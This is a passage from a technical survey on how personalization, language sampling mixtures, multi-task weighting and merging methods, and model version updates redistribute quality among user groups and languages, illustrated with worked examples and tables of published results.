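Separate parameters protect a user from other users' updates, but training on the user's own data can still make the model worse at things it already did well. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call this the personalization tax. They compared eight ways of learning individual preferences on three datasets, mostly with reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They then checked for losses on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety. Personalization lowered results on the safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

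Interference can still occur within one user's model. If a user's comparisons all concern style, they don't reward the model for still recognizing a correct proof or a dangerous answer, and it may get worse at both. If the user's parameters are in an adapter on a frozen model, the damage affects only that user, and removing the adapter restores the original behaviour exactly. Damage from an update to shared parameters is harder to undo.

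Separate reward models for each user were a strong baseline and protected people with minority tastes. A method that combined a shared part with a learned description of each user did up to 6% better, but neither approach adapted well to new users with little data. Two methods designed to learn a new person's preferences from a few examples adapted better but did not protect minority users, so none of the four served new users with rare tastes well.

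How much a user can gain from personalization depends on how much people disagree. Dong and colleagues looked at the five people who had rated the most pairs of summaries in one dataset, and the majority verdict already matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time. In a synthetic dataset with eight simulated users, it matched one of them only 33% of the time. Personalization can help users like that one much more. People are also less consistent than simulated users, so no method could predict their choices perfectly.

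*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) similarly finds that personalization can damage factual accuracy. It attributes some of the errors to models mixing signals about the user with factual knowledge in their internal representations. It proposes regulating personalization while the model runs, restoring the factual part where personalization has distorted it.

The size of such losses is hard to measure. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that models fine-tuned to a task or style sometimes answer safety tests incoherently, and that automated judges are unreliable on incoherent answers. Changing the safety benchmark or the judge could change the conclusion about how fine-tuning affected safety. The 20% figure from Dong and colleagues shows that the loss can be serious, but it isn't a general estimate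 for personalized assistants.

### Parameters for a group

A group pools its members' data, so it can support its own parameters more easily than one person can, but separating the group must still be worthwhile. Khan's experiments on language tasks compared the options at the same total rank. One experiment used three tasks: judging the sentiment of a review, spotting paraphrases, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

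| Total rank | One shared adapter | One adapter per task | One adapter per cluster of similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.3% | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| 8 | 77.3% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| 16 | 75.5% | 79.7% | 80.6% |

Clusters did best at every rank, which suggests that complete separation lost some useful transfer. On eight tasks, clusters and separate adapters scored about the same at a total rank of 8 (0.723 and 0.720), but separate adapters did better at a rank of 64 (0.730, against 0.720 for clusters). Sharing among similar tasks seems to help most when there is little capacity to divide, though these differences are small.

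Languages form obvious groups. Dag and colleagues describe two designs that give languages or groups of languages their own parameters. X-MOD adds language-specific modules to an otherwise shared network, and X-ELM trains separate models on subsets of the languages. Both reduce competition between languages, but the developer has to choose the languages in advance.

With X-MOD, an update from French text can't change the Swahili module, but it can still change the layers that all the languages share. The extra storage is modest. If each of 200 languages had a module as large as the 4.2-million-parameter adapter, the model would store 840 million more parameters and use only 4.2 million of them for any one token. Someone has to choose which languages get a module, and a message that mixes two languages needs a rule for picking a module.

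X-ELM removes interference between languages in different subsets, but it also removes any transfer between them. Losing transfer matters most for languages with little text, such as Swahili, which benefited from sharing a small model with English. A separate Swahili model would avoid interference from other languages but have very little training data, so it matters which languages are grouped together.

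### Routers that divide the work themselves

In a mixture of experts, training determines how the parameters are divided, so developers can add experts without deciding whom each one is for. In the 200-language experiment, adding experts helped even though no capacity was reserved for any one language.

Earlier studies that Dag and colleagues cite found that routers specialize by language in the early and late layers and share experts across languages in the middle ones. This makes sense if the first layers mostly process the input words, the last layers choose the output words, and the middle layers handle content that languages have in common. A separate model for each language would duplicate the processing of that common content.

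PMoL (Preference Mixture of LoRAs) puts several adapters in the model and trains a router to combine them, so that different preferences can rely on different adapters. The router receives the text but not the identity of the person who wrote it. It can therefore treat a request for comfort differently from a request for a safety check, but it can't distinguish between two people who send the same message and want different replies.

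*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that illustrates this limit. ArmoRM scores each answer on 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and length. A small gating network reads the prompt and assigns each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It can give safety a large weight for a prompt that could lead to a dangerous answer and a small weight for a mathematics problem.

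ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. Its score for reasoning rose from 86.4 to 97.3 and for difficult chat from 65.1 to 76.8, while ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. Routing is only one possible cause of these changes, because ArmoRM was also trained on ratings for separate objectives. All 19 scores come from the same frozen network, so ArmoRM can't score two objectives differently if that network doesn't represent the difference between them.

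The gate learned its fractions from pooled comparisons, so everyone who sends a given prompt gets the same ones. Because reward models tend to favour long answers whatever their quality, the researchers also subtracted a penalty from each objective so that its score no longer correlated with answer length on a reference dataset. This correction is sensible for most people, but it reduces the influence of a user who really does like long answers, and no router can restore that influence without knowing who the user is.

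### Averaging separately trained models

Developers can also train separate models and combine them afterwards. Rewarded Soups starts several copies from the same parameters, trains each for one objective, and then averages their parameters, weighting each copy by the fraction the user chooses. Personalized Soups applies this to opposing preferences in expertise, informativeness and style. It trains six sets of parameters, one for each side of each preference, and can average them to produce all eight combinations. With ten such pairs of preferences, 20 sets would cover 1,024 combinations. Adding a user requires no further training, only storing a list of fractions.

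The copies can't interfere with each other during training because they share no parameters that are still changing, but interference can return when the copies are averaged. A network with two parameters, both starting at 0, can show how. Suppose each group's loss is the squared distance between one parameter and the value the group wants for it.

| Case | Blunt model | Gentle model | Plain average | TIES-Merging |
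|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups changed different parameters | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Groups changed the same parameter in opposite directions | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the first case the groups don't conflict, since the parameters (1, 1) would serve both perfectly. Averaging halves each change and leaves both groups with a loss of 0.25. Training one model on both groups would have produced (1, 1), so merging is worse here than sharing parameters from the start.

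In the second case the changes nearly cancel. Each group ends up with a loss of 0.81, which for the gentle group is worse than the 0.64 it had with the untrained starting model. Training one model on the sum of the two losses would have produced exactly the same model. When every group is equally sensitive to each parameter, the weighted average of the separate solutions minimizes the weighted sum of the losses. The fractions in the average then determine how much each group counts, as data shares do in ordinary training.

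TIES-Merging tries to prevent both problems. It first discards each model's smallest changes from the starting parameters. Then, for each parameter, it checks whether the positive or the negative changes are larger in total and averages only the changes with that sign. This fixes the first case completely. In the second, the blunt group gets exactly what it wants, but the gentle group's loss rises to 3.24. The method is reasonable for combining skills if the discarded changes are mostly noise. If the changes express what people want, it sets each parameter according to the side that moved it further in total and ignores the other side.

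Real networks have billions of parameters and far more complicated losses, but the evidence on language models fits the simple case. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, merged models served the worst-off preference less well than a single model trained to follow stated preferences, except in the summarization task, where the objectives hardly conflicted.

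## Experiments that change the training weights on purpose

When users share parameters, the developer's main control is how much weight each group gets in training. If a group's share of the training data acts as its weight, changing the shares should shift quality from some groups to others. Researchers have tried this with languages, image styles and groups of people with different opinions.

### Sampling by a power of corpus size

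Developers of multilingual models usually give small languages more than their natural share of the training data, by a standard formula:

share of a language = (size of its corpus)^a / sum over all languages of (size of corpus)^a

With an exponent a of 1, each language's share is proportional to its corpus. With an exponent of 0, all shares are equal. For three corpora of 90, 9 and 1 units, the formula gives these shares:

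| Exponent | Corpus of 90 | Corpus of 9 | Corpus of 1 | Passes over the smallest corpus in 100 units of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 15 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

At an exponent of 0.3, a token from the smallest corpus counts about 23 times as much as one from the largest. Conneau and colleagues varied the exponent in a model of 100 languages. Higher values helped English and French and hurt Swahili and Urdu, as the theory predicts for a model short of capacity. They chose 0.3 because it gave the best overall results, but the best exponent depends on how the average weights each language.

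Smoothing also makes the model read small corpora many times. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, calculate that with an exponent of 0.3 and a trillion training tokens, a model would read the smallest languages in a common web corpus more than 100 times. Their alternative limits the repetition:

1. Fix the total training budget and the largest number of passes allowed over any corpus.
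2. Start with the smallest corpus. If an equal split of the budget would exceed its limit, give it only as much training as the limit allows. Otherwise give it the equal split.
3. Subtract that amount from the budget and repeat with the next smallest corpus.

With a budget of 10 units and a limit of one pass, the three corpora get 45%, 45% and 10%. With a budget of 100 units, every corpus reaches its limit and the shares return to 90%, 9% and 1%. A small language's weight therefore falls as training gets longer. Swahili's share is 0.09% in the full-length UniMax mixture, compared with 0.51% at an exponent of 0.3.

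### Who gained and who lost

Chung and colleagues trained models with each mixture, trained them further on questions in nine languages, and tested how well they found answers in a passage. The table shows four of the languages and the average of all nine, calculated from the individual scores.

| Language | 1.2 billion parameters: exponent 1 | Exponent 0.3 | UniMax | 13 billion parameters: exponent 1 | Exponent 0.3 | UniMax |
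|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.7 | 76.2 | 76.5 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| Russian | 77.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 82.9 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Bengali | 79.4 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Swahili | 80.0 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| All nine | 80.1 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

Quality moved between groups, but unevenly. English's share of the training data fell from 47.7% with proportional sampling to about 1% with UniMax, but its score fell by only 2.2 points in the smaller model and 1.0 in the larger. Chung and colleagues attribute the small loss to positive transfer from the other languages. The further training on questions may also have hidden some of the loss. Bengali gained 7.1 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger, and Swahili gained 5.6 and 1.4. The smaller gains in the larger model fit the theory that training weights matter less when a model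 has enough capacity for every group, although Russian's score fell only in the larger model.

The mixture also affects the vocabulary, which the researchers built separately for each sampling method. Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.3 cut the share of entries in the Latin alphabet from 67% to 54% and raised the share in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, from 0.5% to 2.2%.

Extra weight can also do harm if it comes from repeating the same text. With an exponent of 0.3, the 1.2-billion-parameter model showed no obvious overfitting on Yoruba, the language with the least text. A 3.7-billion-parameter model overfitted slightly, and the 13-billion-parameter model overfitted clearly. Chung and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times did as much harm as halving the model's size, so repeating a small language's text may hurt other languages too.

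Avoiding repeats may explain why UniMax matched or beat the 0.3 mixture in eight of nine languages at the smaller size. Many of those differences were only a few tenths of a point, but they suggest that the 0.3 mixture wasn't on the Pareto front. At 13 billion parameters, UniMax did better in five languages and worse in four.

UniMax weights languages almost equally, however many people speak them. For mT5, an earlier model that used an exponent of 0.3, Chung and colleagues divided each language's share of training by its share of the world's native speakers. The result ranged from about one seventh for the most underrepresented language to over 900 for the most overrepresented. The five most underrepresented were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi, and European languages tended to be better represented. The measure leaves out second-language speakers, who include many speakers of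 Swahili. Chung and colleagues suggest that future methods should consider speakers as well as languages.

### Choosing the mixture from stated weights

A language's share of the data need not match its importance to the developer, because text in one language also teaches the model about others. In *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the developer gives each language a weight, and the method then looks for the data shares that minimize the weighted sum of the languages' losses.

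The method measures how much each language helps every other using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among contributors. A language's Shapley value is the amount by which adding it lowers the loss, averaged over every order in which the languages could be added. Suppose Spanish text alone lowers the loss on Spanish by 6, French text alone lowers it by 4, and both together lower it by 7. French contributes 4 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 2.5. The same calculation gives Spanish a value of 4.5.

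The researchers rescale these values so that the most helpful language for each target scores 1 and the others score between 0 and 1. They then predict

loss on language j = base loss of j × (sum over languages i of share of i × helpfulness of i to j)^(−γ_j)

The base loss depends on the numbers of parameters and tokens, and γ_j is a fitted constant. If training on one language didn't help with the others, the best share for a language would rise with its weight, but less than proportionally, much as in the formula of Rolf and colleagues.

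Exact Shapley values for ten languages would require training 1,023 models. Cao and colleagues instead train one model and, at each step, take the dot product of one language's training gradient and another's gradient on held-out text. They multiply each dot product by the learning rate and add up the results over the run to estimate how much the first language's updates lowered the second's loss. The values barely changed between models of 50 million and 243 million parameters, so a developer can measure them on a small model.

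The researchers then weighted ten languages equally and trained a 243-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each mixture:

| Mixture | English share | Total loss over ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley method | 26.0% | 24.11 |
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 24.44 |
| Exponent 0.5 | 13.2% | 24.68 |
| Proportions in Common Crawl, a web archive | 61.4% | 25.49 |
| Proportions in FineWeb-2, a filtered web corpus | 80.6% | 27.13 |

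The gain over equal shares averages 0.033 per language, or about 3% more probability on the correct next token. Equal weights produced very unequal shares of the data. French and Spanish each got only 1.5%, presumably because the method predicts that the model will learn much of what it needs for them from other languages. The published totals don't show whether French and Spanish users ended up worse off.

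The imbalance was greater when the goal was average accuracy across five languages on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose how a passage continues. The Shapley mixture was 95.7% English and 4.0% Croatian, with 0.1% each for German, French and Spanish. It gave an average accuracy of 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares and 35.5% for the FineWeb-2 proportions.

### Weights that follow the worst-served group

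Another approach lets training set the weights according to how each group is doing. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add the user's group to the prompt and change the objective of direct preference optimization from the average loss to

minimize the largest of the groups' average losses

This has the same solution as minimizing a weighted sum in which an opponent always chooses the weights that make the sum as large as possible. Training alternates between the two sides:

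1. Draw a group with probability equal to its data share, and draw one of its comparisons.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss / data share), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the parameters with that comparison's gradient, multiplied by the group's weight and divided by its data share.

Dividing by the data share cancels the advantage that larger groups would otherwise have. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.8 and 0.4, a step size of 1 moves the weights to about 60% and 40% after an average round. If the losses stayed the same for five rounds, the weights would reach 88% and 12%.

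Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on opinion data from different groups. Compared with methods without the robust objective, they report better results for the worst-served groups, smaller differences in loss between groups and more accurate predictions. They acknowledge that protecting the worst-served group may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between the two goals. MaxMin-RLHF and MAESTRO apply a similar principle to rewards instead of losses. Like MAESTRO, the method Ramesh and colleagues tested can give a large weight to a group that extra training barely helps, in this case because the group's raters contradict one another.

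### Bargaining over each update

Nash-MTL (MTL stands for multi-task learning) changes how training combines the groups' gradients at every step. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each task as a player and the direction of the update as the thing to agree on. If the players don't agree, the parameters stay as they are. Among steps Δ of limited length, the method chooses the one that maximizes

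sum over tasks i of log(gradient of task i · Δ)

The dot product measures how much the step lowers the task's loss. Because of the logarithm, a given percentage improvement in gain counts equally for every task. The solution is a sum of the gradients, each weighted by 1 divided by its task's gain, so a task that would gain little gets more weight.

John Nash proved that only one solution to a bargaining problem satisfies four conditions:

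- No other agreement is better for one player without being worse for another.
- Exchanging the players' positions doesn't change the outcome.
- Removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change the outcome.
- Multiplying one player's utility by a constant doesn't change the agreement.

The last condition prevents a task from getting more influence just because its loss is measured in larger numbers. It also means that doubling the blunt group's gradient, as happens when a batch has twice as many blunt examples, has no effect.

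FairGrad, by Ban and Ji (2024), generalizes this to a family of rules with an adjustable number f:

maximize the sum over tasks i of (gradient of task i · Δ)^(1−f) / (1−f)

At f = 0 this is the plain sum of gains, and it gives the Nash solution as f approaches 1. Very large values of f maximize the smallest gain. The larger f is, the more strongly training favours whichever group gains least. The table applies these rules to the conflicting blunt gradient (2, 0) and gentle gradient (−1, 1) from the two-parameter network, with a learning rate of 0.1 and steps of equal length.

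| Rule | Change in blunt group's loss | Change in gentle group's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, two blunt examples per gentle one | −0.268 | +0.089 |
| Plain sum, equal numbers | −0.200 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining, f = 1 | −0.108 | −0.077 |
| f = 2 | −0.100 | −0.083 |
| Largest smallest gain | −0.089 | −0.089 |

The last three rows wouldn't change with the makeup of the batch if the calculation used each group's average gradient. A developer who wants group size to affect the result can add it back. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives each task's logarithm its own weight, and Nash-MTL is the case where those weights are equal.

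These rules divide the improvement in each training step, not the final results. Cousins points out that most welfare functions need non-negative utilities, which a negated loss doesn't provide. Nash-MTL avoids this problem by counting only improvements over the current model, so it doesn't compensate a group that was already badly served when training began.

In its main test, Nash-MTL predicted several properties of molecules. A shared network trained on the plain sum of losses had errors that were on average 178% worse than those of separate networks. Nash-MTL reduced this gap to 62%, and a simple baseline that only removed differences in scale between the losses reduced it to 78%. Most of the improvement over the plain sum may therefore have come from removing the accidental weights that those differences create, and much less from bargaining over conflicts.

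### Whether the elaborate methods do better

In separate 2022 studies, Kurin and colleagues and Xin and colleagues questioned whether such methods are needed. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) summarizes the two studies as showing that minimizing a simple average of the losses can reach the same Pareto front as methods that need more computation. One of the 2022 studies also suggests that methods for avoiding gradient conflicts may help mainly by limiting overfitting, and that stopping training earlier often works just as well.

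Royer and colleagues ran their own comparison on pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles. They searched for good fixed training weights by training 12 networks in parallel. Every five epochs, they replaced the worst quarter with copies of the best quarter and slightly changed the copies' training weights. The table gives the accuracy of a small network trained in three ways, the last being the gradient surgery of Yu and colleagues.

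| Style | Equal weights | Tuned weights | Gradient surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 56.3% | 58.3% | 53.6% |
| Infographics | 20.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Paintings | 41.0% | 41.3% | 37.3% |
| Quick drawings | 60.7% | 63.6% | 55.6% |
| Photographs | 55.6% | 60.4% | 50.4% |
| Sketches | 46.6% | 45.0% | 41.5% |
| Average | 46.8% | 48.0% | 42.8% |

Tuning the weights raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on sketches and on infographics, which already had the lowest. The search ranked networks by average accuracy, so it could accept a loss on one style for a larger gain on others. Gradient surgery did worse than equal weights on every style, though Royer and colleagues note that such methods were designed for several tasks on the same inputs. On a dataset of that kind, with eight tasks about photographs of faces, all the methods they report for a six-layer network had average accuracies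 between 91.18% and 91.28%.

They also measured how often pairs of gradients conflicted. As networks got larger, sharing parameters generally worked better relative to using separate networks of the same size, but the frequency of conflicts changed little with size or with the weights. On one dataset, changing the learning rate produced 27 times as much variance in that frequency as changing the network's width. On the pictures in six styles, changing the learning rate produced about six times as much variance as changing the width, but only twice as much as changing the depth. Conflicts were often more common late in training, while the loss was still falling, so removing them at every step may waste memory and computing.

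Methods that reach the same front differ in which point on it they choose. Suppose one set of fixed weights gives two groups losses of 1.0 and 1.4, and another set gives 1.1 and 1.2. A new method that also gives 1.1 and 1.2 does no better than changing the weights, but it would look much better for the second group if researchers compared it only with the first set. Losses of 1.0 and 1.2 would be a real advance because, compared with either set of weights, one group would do better and the other no worse. A fair test therefore compares a method with a whole range of fixed weights. Hoang and colleagues compared their conflict-aware rules with balanced language sampling, so tuned weights might have achieved part of the gain.

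The elaborate methods may still save effort, since the number of possible weightings grows exponentially with the number of groups. But Royer and colleagues found that the ranking of weights was similar across network sizes, so developers can search on a small network first. Fixed weights also can't reach every point on some Pareto fronts, as Hu and colleagues proved for narrow linear networks. Royer and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in practice, but they accept that more advanced methods may do better in some cases.

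## Observations of who gains and loses when a model version is replaced

Researchers who study training weights can change only the weights. A company that replaces one version of an assistant with another usually changes the data, training method and network size together, and the new version starts answering everyone at once. Comparing the two versions can show who gained and who lost, but it is much harder to tell from the comparison whether groups of users were competing for capacity.

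### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose a new version raises accuracy on a test from 80% to 85%. It might have fixed 5% of the cases and broken none, or fixed 10% and broken 5%. A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that flip this way, which is 5% in the second scenario.

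The rate doesn't show which users had cases that went from right to wrong. Suppose the test has 900 cases from a large group and 100 from a small one, and the old version was 80% accurate for both.

| Group | Correct before | Broken | Fixed | Correct after | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group (900 cases) | 720 | 10 | 95 | 805 | 89% |
| Small group (100 cases) | 80 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 45% |
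| Everyone | 800 | 50 | 100 | 850 | 85% |

If the broken and fixed cases had been spread across the groups in proportion to their size, both groups would have reached 85%, and the overall accuracy and flip rate would have been the same. A developer therefore has to count flips separately for each group. Similarly, restoring the average loss across 50 languages could still leave 32 of them worse off.

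Counting flips also requires a correct answer. If a new version replies more bluntly to the panicking presenter, that is a negative flip for a user who wanted reassurance and a fix for a user who wanted candour. Researchers have mostly counted flips on tests with agreed answers, so we can learn little from the counts about disagreements over taste.

### Flips that nobody caused

Retraining the same network produces flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images one was right and the other wrong. If those images split evenly between the two, replacing one network with the other breaks 5.2% of cases without changing average accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, with one of the accurate classifiers broke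 about 3%.

Flip rates are hard to compare between models of different accuracy, because a model that makes few errors can't break many cases. Yan and colleagues divide the flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions made their errors independently. In the example, independent errors would break 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of the cases, so a rate of 5% is about 42% of that, which means the two versions tend to fail on the same cases, but far from always.

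Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same in language tasks. They trained the language model BERT twice for each task, with different random seeds. On four tasks, the second version got 2.3% to 4.2% of cases wrong that the first had got right, while accuracy changed by less than one point. They also replaced BERT with a larger version. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but the larger model got 2.8% of cases wrong that the smaller one had got right, about eight times the gain.

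To find out which cases broke, Xie and colleagues generated 500 sentence pairs for each of several kinds of paraphrase. When one sentence replaced an adjective with a synonym, the smaller model made almost no errors, but the larger one failed 42% of the pairs after the smaller one had got them right. For one kind of change between the active and passive voice, that share was 90%. Models tended to pass or fail nearly all the pairs of a given kind, and which kinds they failed depended on the random seed. An update could therefore make a model worse for a whole group of users who phrase things similarly, even if nothing in the training was aimed at them.

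Retraining a model with the same size, data and training method broke a few percent of the cases. Breaking that many cases is therefore no evidence that an update moved capacity from one group to another. To show that, a researcher would first have to measure how often the group's cases break when the developer retrains the old version without changes.

Larger updates cause more negative flips. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, tested models that turn spoken-style requests, such as asking for directions to a concert, into commands for a virtual assistant. They count negative flips as a share of the new version's errors, which would be 50 out of 150, or 33%, in the example. Moving to a larger pretrained network raised accuracy by 1.3 points, but about a quarter of the remaining errors were on requests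 the old version had handled correctly.

### Whether anyone can predict the flips

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, August 2026) tested whether a developer could identify the cases that an update is likely to break. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases from four families of more recent open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows both updates of Alibaba's Qwen. They measure flips as a share of the cases the old version got right, so their rate in the example would be 50 out of 800, or 6.25%.

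| Test | Qwen2 to Qwen2.5: accuracy | Correct answers broken | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3: accuracy | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +8.2 points | 274 of 999 (27%) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4%) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | +19.6 | 152 of 2,510 (6%) | +7.5 | 180 of 3,437 (5%) |
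| Short programs (MBPP) | +8.5 | 29 of 248 (12%) | +2.8 | 40 of 296 (14%) |

Qwen3's 2.1-point gain on the 3,000-question knowledge test amounts to about 63 questions. It got 365 questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, so it must have corrected about 428 of Qwen2.5's wrong answers. Some of these changes probably come from lucky guesses, which a new model can easily miss. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and Qwen2.5 got only 41.5% of them right.

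Sheng and Lu tried several signals for predicting which answers would break, including how confident each version was and how differently the two versions scored the same text. They report the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen answer that broke above a randomly chosen answer that survived, where guessing gives 0.5. On the knowledge test, the new version's confidence scored 0.83 for the first Qwen update and 0.85 for the second. These scores assume that the developer knows which of the old version's answers were right, and without that knowledge they fell to 0.61 and 0.63. For programs and hard mathematics, comparing the two versions often added information that confidence missed, though no signal was best across all tasks or updates.

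The old version's confidence only partly predicted which cases broke. Qwen2.5's low confidence predicted the flips from right to wrong fairly well on the knowledge test (0.81), but did no better than guessing on one of the programming tests (0.45), which had only 15 flips. Sheng and Lu classify the cases by task, not by user, so their results don't show whose questions broke. Qwen3 also has more parameters than Qwen2.5 and was trained differently, and it isn't clear from the flips how much each change contributed.

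### English varieties from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared user groups in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, using messages in ten varieties of English. These were standard American and British English, and African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. The messages came from letters, text messages and social media posts on everyday subjects, and native speakers of each variety rated the replies on five-point scales.

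GPT-3.5 already treated the groups differently. Speakers of the other eight varieties rated its replies as 9% worse at understanding the message, 15% more condescending and 19% more stereotyping, compared with replies to the two standard varieties. Its replies also kept 72% to 78% of the distinctive features of the standard varieties, but only 2% to 16% of those of the other eight. Among these eight, it kept more features of varieties with more potential speakers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text may explain this, but they had no count of the text in each variety. Their explanation would fit the idea that a group's share of the data acts as its weight.

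They then told both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to match the style of the message, and compared the ratings.

| Change in rating, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | All ten varieties | The eight less favoured varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the message | +10% | +10% |
| Warmth | +6% | +7% |
| Friendliness | +6% | +6% |
| Formality | −20% | −18% |
| Stereotyping | +18% | +14% |

Speakers of the less favoured varieties gained in understanding and warmth but also got more stereotyped replies. One Singaporean rater called the exaggerated Singlish in a reply slightly cringeworthy. Replies to speakers of the standard varieties worsened more, with stereotyping up 39% and demeaning content up 25%, compared with 1% for the other eight varieties. A developer who tracked only the gap between the groups would count this as progress, even though the gap narrowed because the better-served groups got worse replies, which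 helped no one else.

Fleisig and colleagues compared the models only on replies in which they had to imitate the user. They didn't test GPT-4's ordinary replies, so most users may have experienced the change differently. The raters lived mainly in Europe and North America, and at most two people rated each reply. OpenAI has not published the size or training mixture of either model. A better understanding of Jamaican English could come from more capacity, more Jamaican text or different preference training, and the ratings are consistent with all three.

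### What preference training favours in ten open lineages

Open models allow a cleaner comparison. In *Answering in the User's Variety* (October 2026), Kou, Li and colleagues studied ten lineages. A lineage is the set of copies of a model that its developers released, one after each stage of training. All copies in a lineage have the same number of parameters, so a difference between two stages can't come from a change in size.

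One study had native speakers rewrite 287 requests in several varieties of English, keeping the content the same, and measured how closely the replies matched the user's variety. A score of 1 means the replies differ between varieties as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all. In the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the score for British spelling was 0.171 after pretraining, 0.120 after training on sample instructions and 0.058 after direct preference optimization. For African American English, it started at only 0.022 and fell to nearly zero. Judging by the replies alone, post-training seems to move the model toward Standard English for everybody.

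But two models that give everyone standard replies may have learned different preferences. To look for these, Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English. They measured how much a training stage changed the probability of each, as a logarithm per token, and computed

matching bonus = (matching reply's gain − standard reply's gain, when the user writes in the variety) − (the same difference, when the user writes in Standard English)

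A positive bonus means the update favours matching this kind of user. The bonus from preference optimization was negative in nine of the ten lineages for African American English and in six for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. For British and Australian spelling, it was not detectably negative in nine.

The update favoured matching British and Australian spelling over the other two varieties in all ten lineages, after adjusting for each reply's length and how likely it already was. The average difference was 0.020 per token, which over a 100-token reply adds up to 2 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 7 in relative probability.

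The result depends on the adjustment. Without it, the largest OLMo 2 model had the opposite preference, because its update raised the probability of previously unlikely replies far more than any other update did. Kou and colleagues also chose this test after registering their plan. Their registered analysis found an effect in the same direction in nine lineages, but it was statistically clear in only two. Support from other updates is reasonably good, however. The adjusted difference was also positive in 12 of 14 further updates, most of them in popular families such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and was never reversed.

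A shortage of capacity is an unlikely explanation, because the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could still produce dialect features when asked. It used features of African American English at 57% of their rate in authentic text when the researchers requested that variety, and at about 1% otherwise. Less than 1% of the prompts in its preference data contained recognizable features of these dialects, so a tiny part of the data may have set the preference.

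Kou and colleagues then added pairs that favoured replies in African American English or Singlish to the preference data for a smaller, 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the total, made no difference on features the pairs had not covered. With 60,000, or a third of the total, the model matched its users' dialect more in all four training runs. It also began using dialect features in replies to people who wrote in Standard English, up to about one per 100 words.

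This is interference, even though the message shows which variety the user writes. Changing the training data removed most of it. The calibrated pairs reward the model for matching how much dialect a user writes and for answering Standard English users in Standard English. With these pairs, the same small model matched dialect users more, with no detectable increase in dialect for the others. So the model had the capacity for both behaviours but had not learned from the one-sided pairs when to use each.

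A user with a low matching bonus is not necessarily worse off. Some people who speak a stigmatized variety don't want a chatbot to use it, and an African American rater in the study by Fleisig and colleagues was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea. Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers to decide whether a model should match them. The bonus measures which users the update favours matching, but not whether those users want to be matched.

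### Scores by language in a developer's documentation

Developers publish some results by language, though rarely in a form that makes it easy to compare versions. Anthropic's *Multilingual Support*, a page of technical documentation, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in English and in professional translations. A later edition, *多语言支持*, gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. Dividing the older model's scores by its English score of 90.1% puts them on the same scale.

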